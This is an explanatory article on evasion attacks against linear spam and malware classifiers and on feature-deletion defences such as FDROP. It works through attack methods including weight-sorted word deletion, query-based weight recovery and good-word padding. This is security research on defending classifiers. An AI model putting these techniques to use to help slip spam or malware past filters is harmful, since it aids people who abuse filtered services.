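# Feature deletion and feature selection as defences against evasion attacks on classifiers

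## What is an evasion attack, and what does it mean to delete a feature?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate email, using rules learned from labelled examples. In an evasion attack, someone alters a malicious input after training so that the classifier labels it legitimate. Spammers were doing this before researchers had a name for it, by misspelling suspicious words, breaking them up with punctuation, and padding messages with words from ordinary correspondence. Malware authors disguise their files in similar ways.

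One family of defences works on features, which are measured properties of an input, such as whether an email contains the word "cheap". The defender decides which features the classifier uses and how much each one counts, and can sometimes keep those choices secret. How well these defences work once the attacker adapts to them is an old question that is only partly settled.

### From an email to a score

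An email filter might have a dictionary of five words: cheap, pills, click, meeting, thanks. It represents each email as a list of five binary features, with 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent. "Cheap pills, click here" becomes (1, 1, 1, 0, 0). The list does not record word order or words outside the dictionary, such as "here".

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and decides by the sign of the total:

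$$g(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

Here $x$ is the list of features, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ the bias. A positive score means spam. The table uses invented weights and a bias of −1.5 to show the effect of two misspellings in the email.

| Word | Weight | Original email | "pills" misspelled | "cheap" misspelled too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | +1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| pills | +2.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| click | +0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
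| meeting | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| thanks | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **+2.8** | **+0.8** | **−0.7** |

After two misspellings the filter lets the message through, though a human reader still understands it. The spammer could also have added innocent words. Inserting "meeting" and "thanks" lowers the score to +0.3, which is still slightly too high to pass, but inserting "meeting" and misspelling "pills" would get the message through.

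Real filters differ mostly in scale. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, extracted more than 20,000 words from the first 5,000 messages of a public email collection and kept 500 as features. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) note in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* that the widely used SpamAssassin filter also relies on a linear classifier. Linear classifiers are fast, need little memory, and make decisions that people can understand by reading the weights. Attackers can read the weights too, and according to Biggio and Roli (2017) in *Wild Patterns*, the early attacks on spam filters started with the words whose weights were largest in absolute value.

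### Tampering before and after training

The designer of a classifier fits its weights to a labelled training set, then measures its performance on a separate labelled test set. This procedure assumes that both sets and the later live traffic follow the same distribution. An adversary who reacts to the classifier breaks that assumption.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the malicious inputs at test time, when the classifier's weights are already fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data, so the classifier learns bad weights. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, simulated one form of poisoning by flipping the labels of training samples at rates of 5% and 15%. A backdoor attack requires access at both stages, because the attacker plants a trigger pattern in the training data and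 presents the same trigger at test time. According to the US standards institute, NIST (2025), backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require both.

Many papers call poisoning "causative" and evasion "exploratory", as do Biggio and Roli, but Meymani and Razavi-Far reserve "exploratory" for attacks that probe a model to steal information from it. The distinction between evasion and poisoning matters more than the terms, because a feature that a spammer cannot alter in an email offers no protection if the training labels are false.

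### How a support vector machine sets the weights

Many experiments on evasion use the support vector machine, or SVM, a learning method that looks for a boundary with a wide margin on either side. Write $y = +1$ for a malicious training example and $y = -1$ for a legitimate one. The SVM charges each example a penalty called the hinge loss:

$$\max(0,\; 1 - y\,g(x))$$

The loss is zero only if the score is on the correct side of the boundary by at least 1. In the example above, the original spam scores +2.8, so its loss is zero. With "pills" misspelled, it scores +0.8, which is still correct but less than 1 from the boundary, so the loss is 0.2. With both words gone, the loss is 1.7.

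Minimising this loss alone can produce large weights that suit the training set and little else. The SVM therefore adds a penalty on the weights themselves, a device that goes by the name of regularisation, and minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert_2^2 + C \sum_i \max(0,\; 1 - y_i\,g(x_i))$$

where the first term is half the sum of the squared weights and the designer picks $C$ to set the balance between the two parts.

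The penalty affects how the SVM distributes weight across words. Suppose "cheap" and "pills" always occur together in the training spam and the classifier needs two points from the pair. Weights of 2 and 0 have a sum of squares of 4, while weights of 1 and 1 have a sum of squares of 2, so the penalty favours equal weights. A spammer who then misspells one of the words removes one point from the score, whereas with unequal weights the same change could remove two.

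### Measuring a change

An attacker wants to change the input as little as possible, and four norms are commonly used to measure the size of a change. The table compares changing one pixel of a greyscale image by 100 brightness levels with changing 100 pixels by one level each.

| Norm | What it measures | One pixel by 100 | 100 pixels by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | How many features change | 1 | 100 |
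| L1 | The sum of the sizes of the changes | 100 | 100 |
| L2 | Straight-line distance | 100 | 10 |
| L-infinity | The largest single change | 100 | 1 |

L0 is not strictly a norm, though people usually treat it as one. For binary word features, L0 and L1 both equal the number of words changed, also called the Hamming distance, and L-infinity is 1 for any change.

A sparse attack changes a few features by any amount, while a dense attack changes many features slightly. Demontis and colleagues model sparse attacks with the L1 norm and dense ones with the L2 norm. If the L1 size of the total change is limited, an attacker facing a linear classifier does best to change the feature with the largest absolute weight, moving to the next only when that feature can't be changed any further. Under L2, the smallest change that crosses the classifier's decision boundary shifts every feature in proportion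 to its weight. Sparse attacks are the natural model for spam, because each altered word makes the message somewhat less readable.

The same norms also serve as penalties on the weights. In the example where two words share two points, L1 gives a penalty of 2 however the classifier divides the points, while L-infinity gives 2 for the lopsided split and 1 for the even one.

None of these norms measures whether the altered feature values correspond to anything real. A realizable attack produces a working email, file or program. Many published attacks produce only the feature values, and turning them into a working file can be hard.

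### Measuring how well a classifier holds up

The share of spam a filter catches means little by itself, because a filter that flags everything catches all spam. The true-positive rate is the fraction of malicious inputs that the classifier catches, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of legitimate inputs that it flags by mistake. Security researchers often fix the false-positive rate at 1% so that they can compare filters that wrongly flag the same share of legitimate email. They adjust each filter's decision threshold until it flags one legitimate email in a hundred, then report the true-positive rate at that threshold.

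A single figure is still not enough, because attackers differ in how much they are willing to change. Zhang and colleagues plot the true-positive rate for each number of words the attacker modifies per email, from 0 to 20. Biggio and Roli call such a plot a security evaluation curve. They warn that if one classifier is more accurate than another without an attack, its performance may still collapse sooner under attack.

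Hardness of evasion is one of two summary numbers that recur in this literature. It is the smallest number of feature changes needed to evade the classifier, averaged over malicious inputs. For the five-word filter and its one email the value is 2, because the best single change lowers the score by 2.0 points to +0.8, which is not enough to evade the filter.

Weight evenness is a score for how equally a linear classifier spreads its weight over its features. Zhang and colleagues give the usual definition, which sorts the absolute weights from largest to smallest and compares their running totals with the overall total:

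$$E = \frac{2}{d-1}\left(d - \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{|w_{(1)}| + \dots + |w_{(k)}|}{|w_{(1)}| + \dots + |w_{(d)}|}\right)$$

With $d$ features, the score is 1 when all absolute weights are equal and 0 when only one feature has a nonzero weight. Demontis and colleagues use a simpler ratio, the sum of the absolute weights divided by $d$ times the largest one. The five-word filter scores about 0.79 on the first definition and 0.68 on the second, so evenness figures from papers that use different definitions are not directly comparable. Hardness of evasion is a more direct measure than evenness, because it depends on what an attacker can do to actual inputs, while evenness describes only the weights.

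### What the attacker knows

Biggio and Roli divide the attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the set of features, the learning method, and the trained weights. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows all four. Few real spammers do, but assuming perfect knowledge lets the defender test against the worst case.

An attacker with limited knowledge typically knows the features and the kind of classifier but not the weights or the training data. The attacker usually collects similar data, trains a substitute classifier on it, and attacks the substitute, hoping the same changes will fool the original. In the spam experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker trains the substitute on 500 emails, while the real filter is trained on 2,500.

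The two kinds of attacker also have different goals. One who knows the filter exactly can look for the smallest change that brings the score below zero. An attacker with only a substitute would often fail that way, because an email that barely passes the substitute may not pass the original. It makes more sense for this attacker to set a limit on changes and push the substitute's score as low as that limit allows. Both attacks assume that the attacker knows which features the filter uses, and a defender who hides the features is trying to undermine that assumption.

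NIST uses the terms white-box for full knowledge, gray-box for partial knowledge, and black-box for little or none. A black-box attacker may still be able to query the classifier and see its outputs. Biggio and Roli doubt that an attacker ever has zero knowledge, since anyone attacking a malware detector has at least some idea of what such detectors examine.

Surviving an attack designed for a different kind of classifier is weak evidence that a defence works, and such tests have misled researchers before. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy got past a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files in only 0.025% of cases, and they credited the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli object that the strategy suited linear classifiers and was too simple for nonlinear ones. Šrndić and Laskov later applied a stronger attack, which follows the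 slope of the classifier's score, and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

### Two things called feature deletion

In *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006), feature deletion means that the value of a feature in the input becomes zero at test time. A spammer deletes a feature by misspelling "pills", but deletion can also be accidental, as when a camera has a dead pixel. In worst-case deletion, an imagined adversary zeroes the $K$ features whose loss most harms the decision on a given input. For the email above, the adversary removes "pills" when $K = 1$, and both "pills" and "cheap" when $K = 2$.

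"Deleting a feature" can also describe a change the defender makes to the model. A designer who removes "pills" from the dictionary deletes that feature for every email. This is more clearly called "feature selection."

In a linear classifier, deletion by the attacker is easy to confuse with deletion by the defender because both reduce a feature's contribution to the score to zero. That contribution is the feature's weight times its value, and the attacker sets the value to zero while the defender removes the weight. When a spammer deletes "pills" from one message, the weights stay the same and the filter loses evidence used in its score. When the defender deletes "pills" from the model, the learning method normally refits the remaining weights to compensate, and the spammer no longer gains anything by misspelling the word.

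Globerson and Roweis contrast their adversary with ordinary feature selection. The adversary chooses features separately for each example and deletes those whose removal does the most damage, whereas feature selection looks for one set, common to all examples, that keeps errors low. They also describe an intermediate setting in which the same features are deleted from every input.

### What a defender can do

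A defender can train a classifier so that its weights still give the right answer when the few most useful features are missing. Spreading the weights evenly is meant to force an attacker to change more features before the score crosses zero. Feature selection shortens the list of features, and can take into account how easily an attacker would get around the ones that remain. A classifier can also rely on features that the attack itself needs, though this may only protect against their removal. An attacker cannot easily remove keywords from a malicious PDF without breaking the file, as Demontis and colleagues note, but can easily add new ones. The defender can also hide or randomise the features. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) sets random groups of features to zero in many copies of a file's feature list and takes a majority vote.

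The research began with *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek published attacks on linear filters in 2005, and Globerson and Roweis published work on training against deleted features in 2006. Work on spreading the weights followed in 2009, including Kolcz and Teo's *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*. Attacks that follow the slope of the score came into use from 2013, and most of the field soon turned to deep neural networks. Zhang and colleagues' feature-selection study appeared in a journal in 2016, four years before its open copy, and Demontis and colleagues returned to the choice of weight penalty in 2017. In 2026 Giri and colleagues applied random deletion to malware detection, and Meymani and Razavi-Far examined ordinary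 feature reduction under poisoning, backdoors and test-time perturbations.

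## How does an attacker evade a linear classifier?

An attacker who knows the weights starts from a malicious input $x$ that the classifier flags, and looks for the cheapest changed input $x'$ that it accepts:

$$\min_{x'} \; c(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x') < 0$$

The cost $c$ is whatever the attacker gives up by making the change. For example, a spammer who misspells "pills" probably loses a few buyers. With a linear classifier, the attacker can often solve this problem exactly with simple arithmetic.

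### When every change costs the same

Take binary features, and let each change cost one unit. Deleting a word that is present lowers the score by its weight $w_i$, and inserting an absent word lowers it by $-w_i$. One formula covers both cases:

$$r_i = w_i\,(2x_i - 1)$$

If $r_i$ is positive, changing feature $i$ helps the attacker by that amount. The score is a sum, so the gain from one change does not depend on the others.

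The best attack is therefore to make the changes in order of gain, largest first, until the score drops below zero. If a set of $k$ changes leaves out one of the $k$ largest gains, replacing a weaker change with the missing one lowers the score at least as far. Repeating this ends with the $k$ largest gains, so no other set of $k$ changes lowers the score further. The number of changes at which the score first drops below zero is the minimum for that input, and the average of this minimum over malicious inputs is the hardness of evasion.

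Two invented filters show how much the weights matter. Both have a bias of −3 and flag any message that scores 0 or more. Filter A has weights of 6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, while filter B has a weight of 1.6 on each of its five words. A spam that contains all five words scores 5 on both filters. The spammer deletes words in order of weight:

| Words deleted | Score on filter A | Score on filter B |
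|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | −1.0 | 3.4 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | −2.0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | −2.5 | −1.4 |

The spammer can evade A with one deletion but needs four to evade B. The original scores do not show this difference. The comparison assumes that the spammer can delete any word. If the sales pitch needs the word with weight 6, deleting the other four leaves A's score at 3 and A still blocks the message, whereas any four deletions get it past B.

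### When features can take any value

For continuous features and L2 cost, the attacker wants the shortest straight line to the decision boundary. Write $\delta$ for the change $x' - x$. Reaching the boundary requires $w \cdot \delta = -g(x)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|w \cdot \delta|$ is at most $\lVert w \rVert\,\lVert \delta \rVert$, so the change must have length at least $|g(x)| / \lVert w \rVert$. It has exactly that length only if it runs parallel to $w$. Setting $\delta = -t\,w$ and solving $g(x) - t\lVert w \rVert^2 = 0$ for $t$ gives

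$$x' = x - \frac{g(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

This point has a score of exactly 0. Filters A and B both flag a score of 0, so the attacker would have to go very slightly further.

On filter A, the formula reduces the first feature from 1 to about 0.19 and the other four to about 0.93. On filter B, it reduces all five to 0.375. An email can't contain a fraction of a word, so for word features these distances are only lower bounds on the change a real attack requires. The next table gives the smallest change that reaches the boundary under each norm. The L0 row counts whole deletions, and the other rows allow fractional changes.

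| Norm | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 4 |
| L1 | 0.83 | 3.13 |
| L2 | 0.82 | 1.40 |
| L-infinity | 0.63 | 0.63 |

B's advantage shrinks from fourfold to 1.7-fold under L2 and disappears under L-infinity. For an attacker who can lower every feature a little, only the sum of the weights matters, and it is 8 for both filters. Spreading weight evenly across features therefore helps much more against sparse attacks than against dense ones.

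### Unequal costs and the first game

Some changes harm the attacker's message more than others. A spammer would rather lose an adjective than the name of the product. When the harm differs, making changes in a simple order can fail to find the least harmful way past the classifier, even if the attacker ranks them by score reduction per unit of harm. Suppose a message scores 4. One change lowers the score by 3 and does 2 units of harm, and another lowers it by 5 and does 4 units. The first change ranks higher but leaves the message blocked. Adding the second brings the total harm to 6, whereas the second alone would have got the message through with 4.

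Dalvi and colleagues proved that this general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance quickly, but it is manageable in practice. They rounded the gains to whole numbers and used dynamic programming, which finds the easiest way to make a large reduction in score by combining the easiest ways to make smaller ones. Computing the spammer's best reply took about half a second per email in the slowest of their three scenarios and under 5 milliseconds in the other two.

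Their target was naive Bayes, which was the standard spam filter at the time. It estimates how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate email, takes the logarithm of the ratio, and adds up these logarithms for the words in the message. That makes it a linear classifier whose weights are the log ratios.

In this game, the defender first trains a filter as if no attacker existed. The spammer then finds the disguise with the lowest penalty for each message, and the defender adjusts the filter to expect it. A spam that gets through is worth 20 units to the spammer, who will not accept a larger penalty to disguise it. The penalty is 1 unit per inserted word in one scenario, 0.1 per inserted character in another, and 1 per word replaced with a synonym in a third. The table shows how many of 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list each filter missed when a false alarm is ten times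 as bad for the defender as a miss.

| Attack | Plain naive Bayes | Adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not applicable |
| Inserting words | 481 | 93 |
| Inserting words, priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words was enough to get every spam message past the plain filter. The adjusted filter caught almost all of the spam that had evaded the plain filter through added words and much of the spam that had evaded it through synonyms. It wrongly flagged at most one of the 2,412 legitimate messages.

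For each incoming message, the adjusted filter identifies the spam messages that a spammer could have turned into it, and counts the probability of those originals as evidence of spam. The calculation assumes that the spammer makes only the smallest change needed to evade the filter, so it treats a message as possible camouflage only if undoing a single change would push it back over the threshold. A spammer who inserts a few extra good words, so that removing any one of them would not push the message back over the threshold, should get the same verdict from the adjusted filter as from the plain one. Dalvi and colleagues did not test this strategy, so the recovery in the table was measured only against a spammer who behaves exactly as the defender predicts.

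The game also ran for more rounds, with the spammer modelling each new filter as naive Bayes. When the spammer could only insert words, the defender's results alternated between two values indefinitely. The words that worked in one round became common in spam, so the next filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammer then dropped them, and a round later the filter treated them as signs of legitimate mail again.

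### Finding the weights by asking

A real spammer doesn't have the filter's weights. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) makes the more plausible assumption that the attacker can send test messages and see whether the filter blocks them. The attacker also knows which features the filter uses and starts with one message that it blocks and one that it accepts. The question is how many tests the attacker needs to find a small change that gets a spam message past the filter.

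For continuous features, the attacker can recover the weights almost exactly:

1. Change the blocked message into the accepted one, a feature at a time. When the verdict flips, the feature that changed last must have a nonzero weight.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the message sits almost on the boundary, then move it one unit away.
3. For every other feature, measure how far it has to move before the verdict flips. A feature with twice the weight needs to move half as far, so the distances reveal the relative weights.
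4. Go back to the original spam and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, until the message passes.

Step 4 changes only one feature. The cost of a change is proportional to its size, and its size has no upper limit, so achieving the same reduction with any other feature would cost more. Lowd and Meek proved that the result costs at most $1 + \varepsilon$ times the minimum, for any $\varepsilon$ the attacker chooses, and that the number of tests grows only polynomially with the number of features.

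Binary features can't be changed in small steps, which makes the weights much harder to learn. Even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the classification is NP-complete. Lowd and Meek's algorithm therefore doesn't try to learn the weights. It starts with the accepted message and treats it as the spam message with many changes. It undoes these changes one by one wherever the filter still accepts the result, then tries to replace any two remaining changes with one new one. It stops when neither step works.

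If all changes count equally, the final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. Suppose some acceptable message had fewer than half as many. Its most useful change would then have to be worth more than the two least useful changes in the final message combined, and the algorithm would have found that it could replace those two with that one.

Lowd and Meek tried the algorithm on two spam filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy (logistic regression), trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages with nearly 290,000 features. The simulated spammer could change only 23,000 dictionary words. The median evasion took 23 word changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy. Half of the evasions used at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and the worst used 50% more, which is well within the algorithm's guarantee.

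The spammer needed a median of 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. Restricting the spammer to 1,000 common words cut these medians to 25,000 and 10,000, but each email then needed a few more changes. These figures exclude the 16% of attempts on naive Bayes and 28% on maximum entropy in which the spammer never found a first feature that changed the classification. Lowd and Meek thought that a real spammer would get past this by trying another pair of messages.

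### Good words

It makes more sense for an attacker to find a list of words once and paste it into millions of messages than to run hundreds of thousands of tests to disguise one email. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, also from 2005, Lowd and Meek measured how long such a list has to be to get half of the currently blocked spam through.

When a spammer sent no test messages, adding random dictionary words made a message look more suspicious, because spammers had already padded so much spam with them. The most frequent English words helped a little, but the spammer needed roughly 850 to 2,100 of them. Words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. A spammer can find these by comparing public collections of news articles or discussion posts with public collections of spam.

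A spammer who can send test messages through the filter first finds one that it only just blocks, then adds dictionary words to it one at a time. Any word that gets the message through is a good word. A longer procedure ranks the good words by pairing them with suspicious ones. If a message with one of each still gets through, the good word outweighs the suspicious one.

| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes: words (tests) | Maximum entropy: words (tests) |
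|---|---|---|
| Common in English, rare in spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

When neither filter was under attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spams than naive Bayes. But it was far easier to evade for a spammer who could send test messages, because it had put large negative weights on some words. On a scale where added words totalling −1 get the median blocked spam through, its most negative weight was −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes. The two filters, trained on real email, differed in the same way as filters A and B. When Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, the spammer needed 60% to 100% more words, though naive Bayes was still harder to evade.

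Lowd and Meek considered a filter that gives deliberately inconsistent answers but doubted it would help much, since a spammer can repeat each test and average out the noise. The only remedy that worked for them was frequent retraining. Adding a list of the best good words to spam had reduced the amount blocked, by 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining on messages that contained the attack, both filters blocked about as much as before. But the test spam used the same word lists as the retraining messages, and the experiment didn't simulate spammers looking for new words after the retraining. Retraining works if the defender can do it faster than spammers can find new lists, and Lowd and Meek acknowledged that they assumed and hoped this was the case.

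### Beyond straight boundaries

In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) extended the query attack beyond flat boundaries to any classifier whose flagged inputs or accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two members stays inside the set. These classifiers include linear ones and anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere.

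If the flagged set is convex and the attacker's cost is L1, the attacker can find a low-cost evasion with few tests. All changes of cost up to $C$ form a diamond around the original input, and each corner of the diamond changes just one feature. If the classifier flags every corner, then by convexity it flags everything inside, so evasion must cost more than $C$. If it accepts a corner, the attacker has an evasion at cost $C$. With $D$ features there are only $2D$ corners to test for each $C$, and the attacker can narrow down the lowest cost that allows evasion by repeated halving. A refined version of this search needs fewer tests than Lowd and Meek's method even on linear classifiers, and never estimates the weights. If the accepted set is convex instead, the attacker needs a slower randomised search, in which the number of tests grows roughly as $D^5$.

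Nelson and colleagues proved that under an L2 cost, the number of tests an attacker needs can grow exponentially with the number of features when the flagged set is convex. For 500 features and an attacker who accepts twice the minimum cost, their lower bound is more than $10^{31}$ tests. However, the bound is for the worst convex shape and doesn't protect a linear classifier with continuous features, because an attacker can measure its weights one at a time. Nelson and colleagues also assumed that the attacker can test any list of feature values, while a spammer has to send actual emails.

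An attacker who knows the score function, or has a good substitute for it, can use gradient descent instead of searching by testing, as Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) did in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. The attacker computes the direction in which the score falls fastest, takes a small step that way, and repeats. If a step exceeds the permitted amount of change, the attacker moves back to the edge of the permitted region. This works for any classifier whose score has a slope, including nonlinear support vector machines and neural networks.

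For a linear classifier the slope is $w$ everywhere, so under an L1 limit the method reduces to changing the features with the largest usable weights first. Biggio and colleagues saw this with malicious PDF files, where the features were counts of about 100 structural keywords and the attacker could only add keywords. Five to ten additions got almost every file past a linear SVM set to wrongly flag 0.5% of legitimate files. The attack usually added the same keyword, /Linearized, repeatedly. Attacking a substitute trained on 100 files, labelled by querying the real detector, worked nearly as well as attacking with full knowledge of the detector.

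Neural networks at first appeared much more robust in the same experiments because their score was almost flat far from the boundary, so the descent stopped for lack of a slope to follow. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the attack that pulls the altered file towards known legitimate ones, and evasion became much more successful. The networks, like the nonlinear PDF detector that Šrndić and Laskov first tested, had seemed robust only because the original attack was poorly suited to them.

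By 2018 this had become the usual approach. The survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) describes attackers solving the same optimisation problem for PDF files, executable programs and images by projected gradient descent, the step-and-move-back procedure above. In NIST's 2025 terminology, gradient descent on the true model is a white-box attack and the query methods are black-box attacks. But if a linear filter has binary features that are all equally hard to change, an attacker who knows the weights only needs to sort the gains, because no other attack can succeed with fewer changes.

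## Can a classifier be trained to survive the loss of features?

Frequent retraining worked for Lowd and Meek, but it repairs a filter only after spammers have got past it. Globerson and Roweis wanted to prepare the classifier in advance. Their method, FDROP, needs no examples of real attacks. It trains a support vector machine as if an adversary were going to delete the $K$ most useful features from every input.

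### Charging for the worst deletion

Take $n$ training examples and $d$ features, and write $x_{ij}$ for the value of feature $j$ in example $i$. The labels $y_i$ are +1 and −1 as before, so $y_i\,g(x_i)$ is large when the classifier is confidently right. Feature $j$ contributes $y_i w_j x_{ij}$ to this quantity, so worst-case deletion takes away the $K$ largest contributions. If $s_i$ is their sum, the worst-case hinge loss is

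$$h_i = \max(0,\; 1 - y_i\,g(x_i) + s_i)$$

Filters A and B from the previous section both have a loss of 0 on the intact spam message. With $K = 1$, filter A's loss rises to 2, while filter B's stays at 0.

FDROP puts this loss in place of the ordinary hinge loss and leaves the rest of the support vector machine alone:

$$\min_w \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert_2^2 + C \sum_i h_i$$

The adversary cannot delete the bias. Adding weight to a word that is already among an email's $K$ strongest does not reduce that email's loss, because the adversary deletes that word, so the learner has to find evidence in the other words.

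### From a game to a quadratic program

This is a game in which the learner picks weights to make the loss small and the adversary picks deletions to make it large. Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be 1 if the adversary deletes feature $j$ from example $i$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$s_i = \max_{\alpha_i} \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, y_i w_j x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha_{ij} \in \{0,1\}, \; \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = K$$

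There are more than $10^{79}$ possible deletions for an image of 784 pixels and $K = 50$, so the learner can't write out a separate condition for each. Globerson and Roweis avoid this in three steps.

They first allow fractional deletions, with $\alpha_{ij}$ anywhere between 0 and 1. This gives the adversary no extra power. The sum is linear in the fractions, so shifting some deletion from a less useful feature to a more useful one never lowers the sum, and the adversary can keep doing this until exactly $K$ features are fully deleted.

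The next obstacle is that the formula multiplies two unknowns, $\alpha_{ij}$ and $w_j$, and that one player maximises while the other minimises. Every linear maximisation problem of this kind has a dual, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. The dual here is

$$s_i = \min_{z_i,\, v_i} \; K z_i + \sum_j v_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_i + v_{ij} \ge y_i w_j x_{ij}, \; v_{ij} \ge 0$$

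The number $z_i$ is a threshold. Its best value is the $K$-th largest contribution, and $v_{ij}$ is then the amount by which feature $j$'s contribution exceeds it. On filter A with $K = 2$, the threshold is 0.5, and only the first word's contribution exceeds it, by 5.5. The total is 2 × 0.5 + 5.5 = 6.5, which is also the sum of the two largest contributions. The problem no longer contains the adversary's variables or any product of two unknowns.

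Both players' problems are now minimisations, so the last step merges them:

$$\begin{aligned} \min_{w,\,\xi,\,z,\,v} \quad & \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert_2^2 + C \sum_i \xi_i \\ \text{subject to} \quad & \xi_i \ge 1 - y_i\,g(x_i) + K z_i + \sum_j v_{ij}, \quad \xi_i \ge 0 \\ & z_i + v_{ij} \ge y_i w_j x_{ij}, \quad v_{ij} \ge 0 \end{aligned}$$

A bad choice of $z_i$ and $v_{ij}$ can only overstate the loss, so the minimisation finds the true worst case. This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves in polynomial time, but it can be large. It has one $v_{ij}$ for each feature of each example, so the number of variables grows in proportion to $nd$. For 100 training images of 784 pixels, that is over 78,000 variables, compared with fewer than 900 for an ordinary support vector machine. Globerson and Roweis considered the program feasible for roughly a thousand examples and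 a thousand features.

The method also learns only linear boundaries. An ordinary support vector machine can learn curved ones by replacing the products between inputs with a kernel, a more flexible measure of similarity. But deleting a feature changes the kernel, and Globerson and Roweis did not solve that case.

### Why one deletion set for every input is harder

FDROP's adversary chooses separately for each example which features to delete. This makes the adversary stronger but the calculation easier, because the total loss splits into one problem per example, and sorting the features' contributions solves each one.

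If the adversary has to delete the same $K$ features from every input, the sorting trick fails, because the hinge loss makes the effect of one deletion depend on the others. If an email scores 3 and each of its words contributes 1 point, the first two deletions add nothing to the loss, since the score is still at least 1, but the third adds 1. Deleting a feature may therefore do no harm by itself but raise the loss on hundreds of emails once other features are gone. Training is still convex in the weights, but Globerson and Roweis saw no efficient alternative to trying every set of $K$ features to find the adversary's best choice. With 57 features and ten deletions there are about 43 billion sets, and their experiments often called for a $K$ of about ten.

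FDROP can also be used against uniform deletion, because an adversary who can choose which features to delete from each input does at least as much damage as one who must delete the same features from every input. The drawback is that FDROP trains the classifier for a worse case than it will face.

Ordinary feature selection is even harder, because finding the best $K$ features for a classifier means minimising over the features and the weights together, and that problem isn't convex. Globerson and Roweis suggested instead selecting the features that FDROP's adversary deletes most often. In early trials this did about as well as information gain, a standard way to rank features.

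### What the experiments deleted

Globerson and Roweis started with artificial data in which one of 20 features had a weight of 5 and each of the others had a weight of −2. They trained FDROP with $K = 1$ on complete data, then deleted the strong feature from a growing share of the test examples. The ordinary SVM made more errors as the share grew, while FDROP's error rate stayed roughly constant. FDROP was trained to withstand the loss of exactly this feature, so the test shows little more than that the optimisation works.

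Their larger test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They picked twelve pairs of digits that an SVM confused more than 5% of the time, such as 4 and 9, and trained on only 50 images of each digit. As they deleted more pixels from each test image, up to 150 of the 784, FDROP's error rose more slowly than the SVM's.

But the test deleted pixels at random, while FDROP is designed for an adversary who deletes the most useful ones. Dekel and Shamir (2008), who repeated the protocol in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, describe it as deleting non-zero features uniformly at random. Losing a random pixel usually does much less harm than losing the most useful one, so the best $K$ was small, about 25 for telling 4 from 7 with 50 random deletions. Globerson and Roweis chose $K$ on validation images with as many missing pixels as the test images, so the defender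 knew how many pixels would be missing.

When the 50 worst pixels were removed from some digits, an 8 looked very like a 5, and a 9 very like a 7. If a person would also misread the altered digit, it is hard to expect the classifier to get it right, so $K$ can't sensibly go much higher than 50.

The spam tests followed the same procedure, with 50 training emails.

| | SpamBase | Private mailbox |
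|---|---|---|
| Emails | 4,601 | 5,000 |
| Share of spam | 39.4% | 40% |
| Features | 57 | 185 |
| FDROP compared with SVM | Fewer errors, even with nothing deleted | Fewer errors up to about 20 deletions, then no difference |

On the private mailbox, both methods ended up with an error rate of about 40%, the same as a filter that calls every email legitimate. With 20 words deleted, too little evidence remained for the training method to matter. The advantage on intact SpamBase emails can't come from resisting deletion. Globerson and Roweis attribute that advantage to overfitting by the SVM, which is easy with so few training examples, or to changes in the data over time.

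Spammers also add words, such as "meeting" and "thanks", to their messages. Deletion cannot represent this, because an absent word already has the value 0. FDROP may help a little indirectly, because its adversary also deletes the words most indicative of legitimate mail from legitimate training emails. This discourages the learner from relying on a few large negative weights, which good-word attacks exploit. But FDROP gives no guarantee against a spammer who adds words, and none of these experiments added any.

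### A larger spam test and other kinds of change

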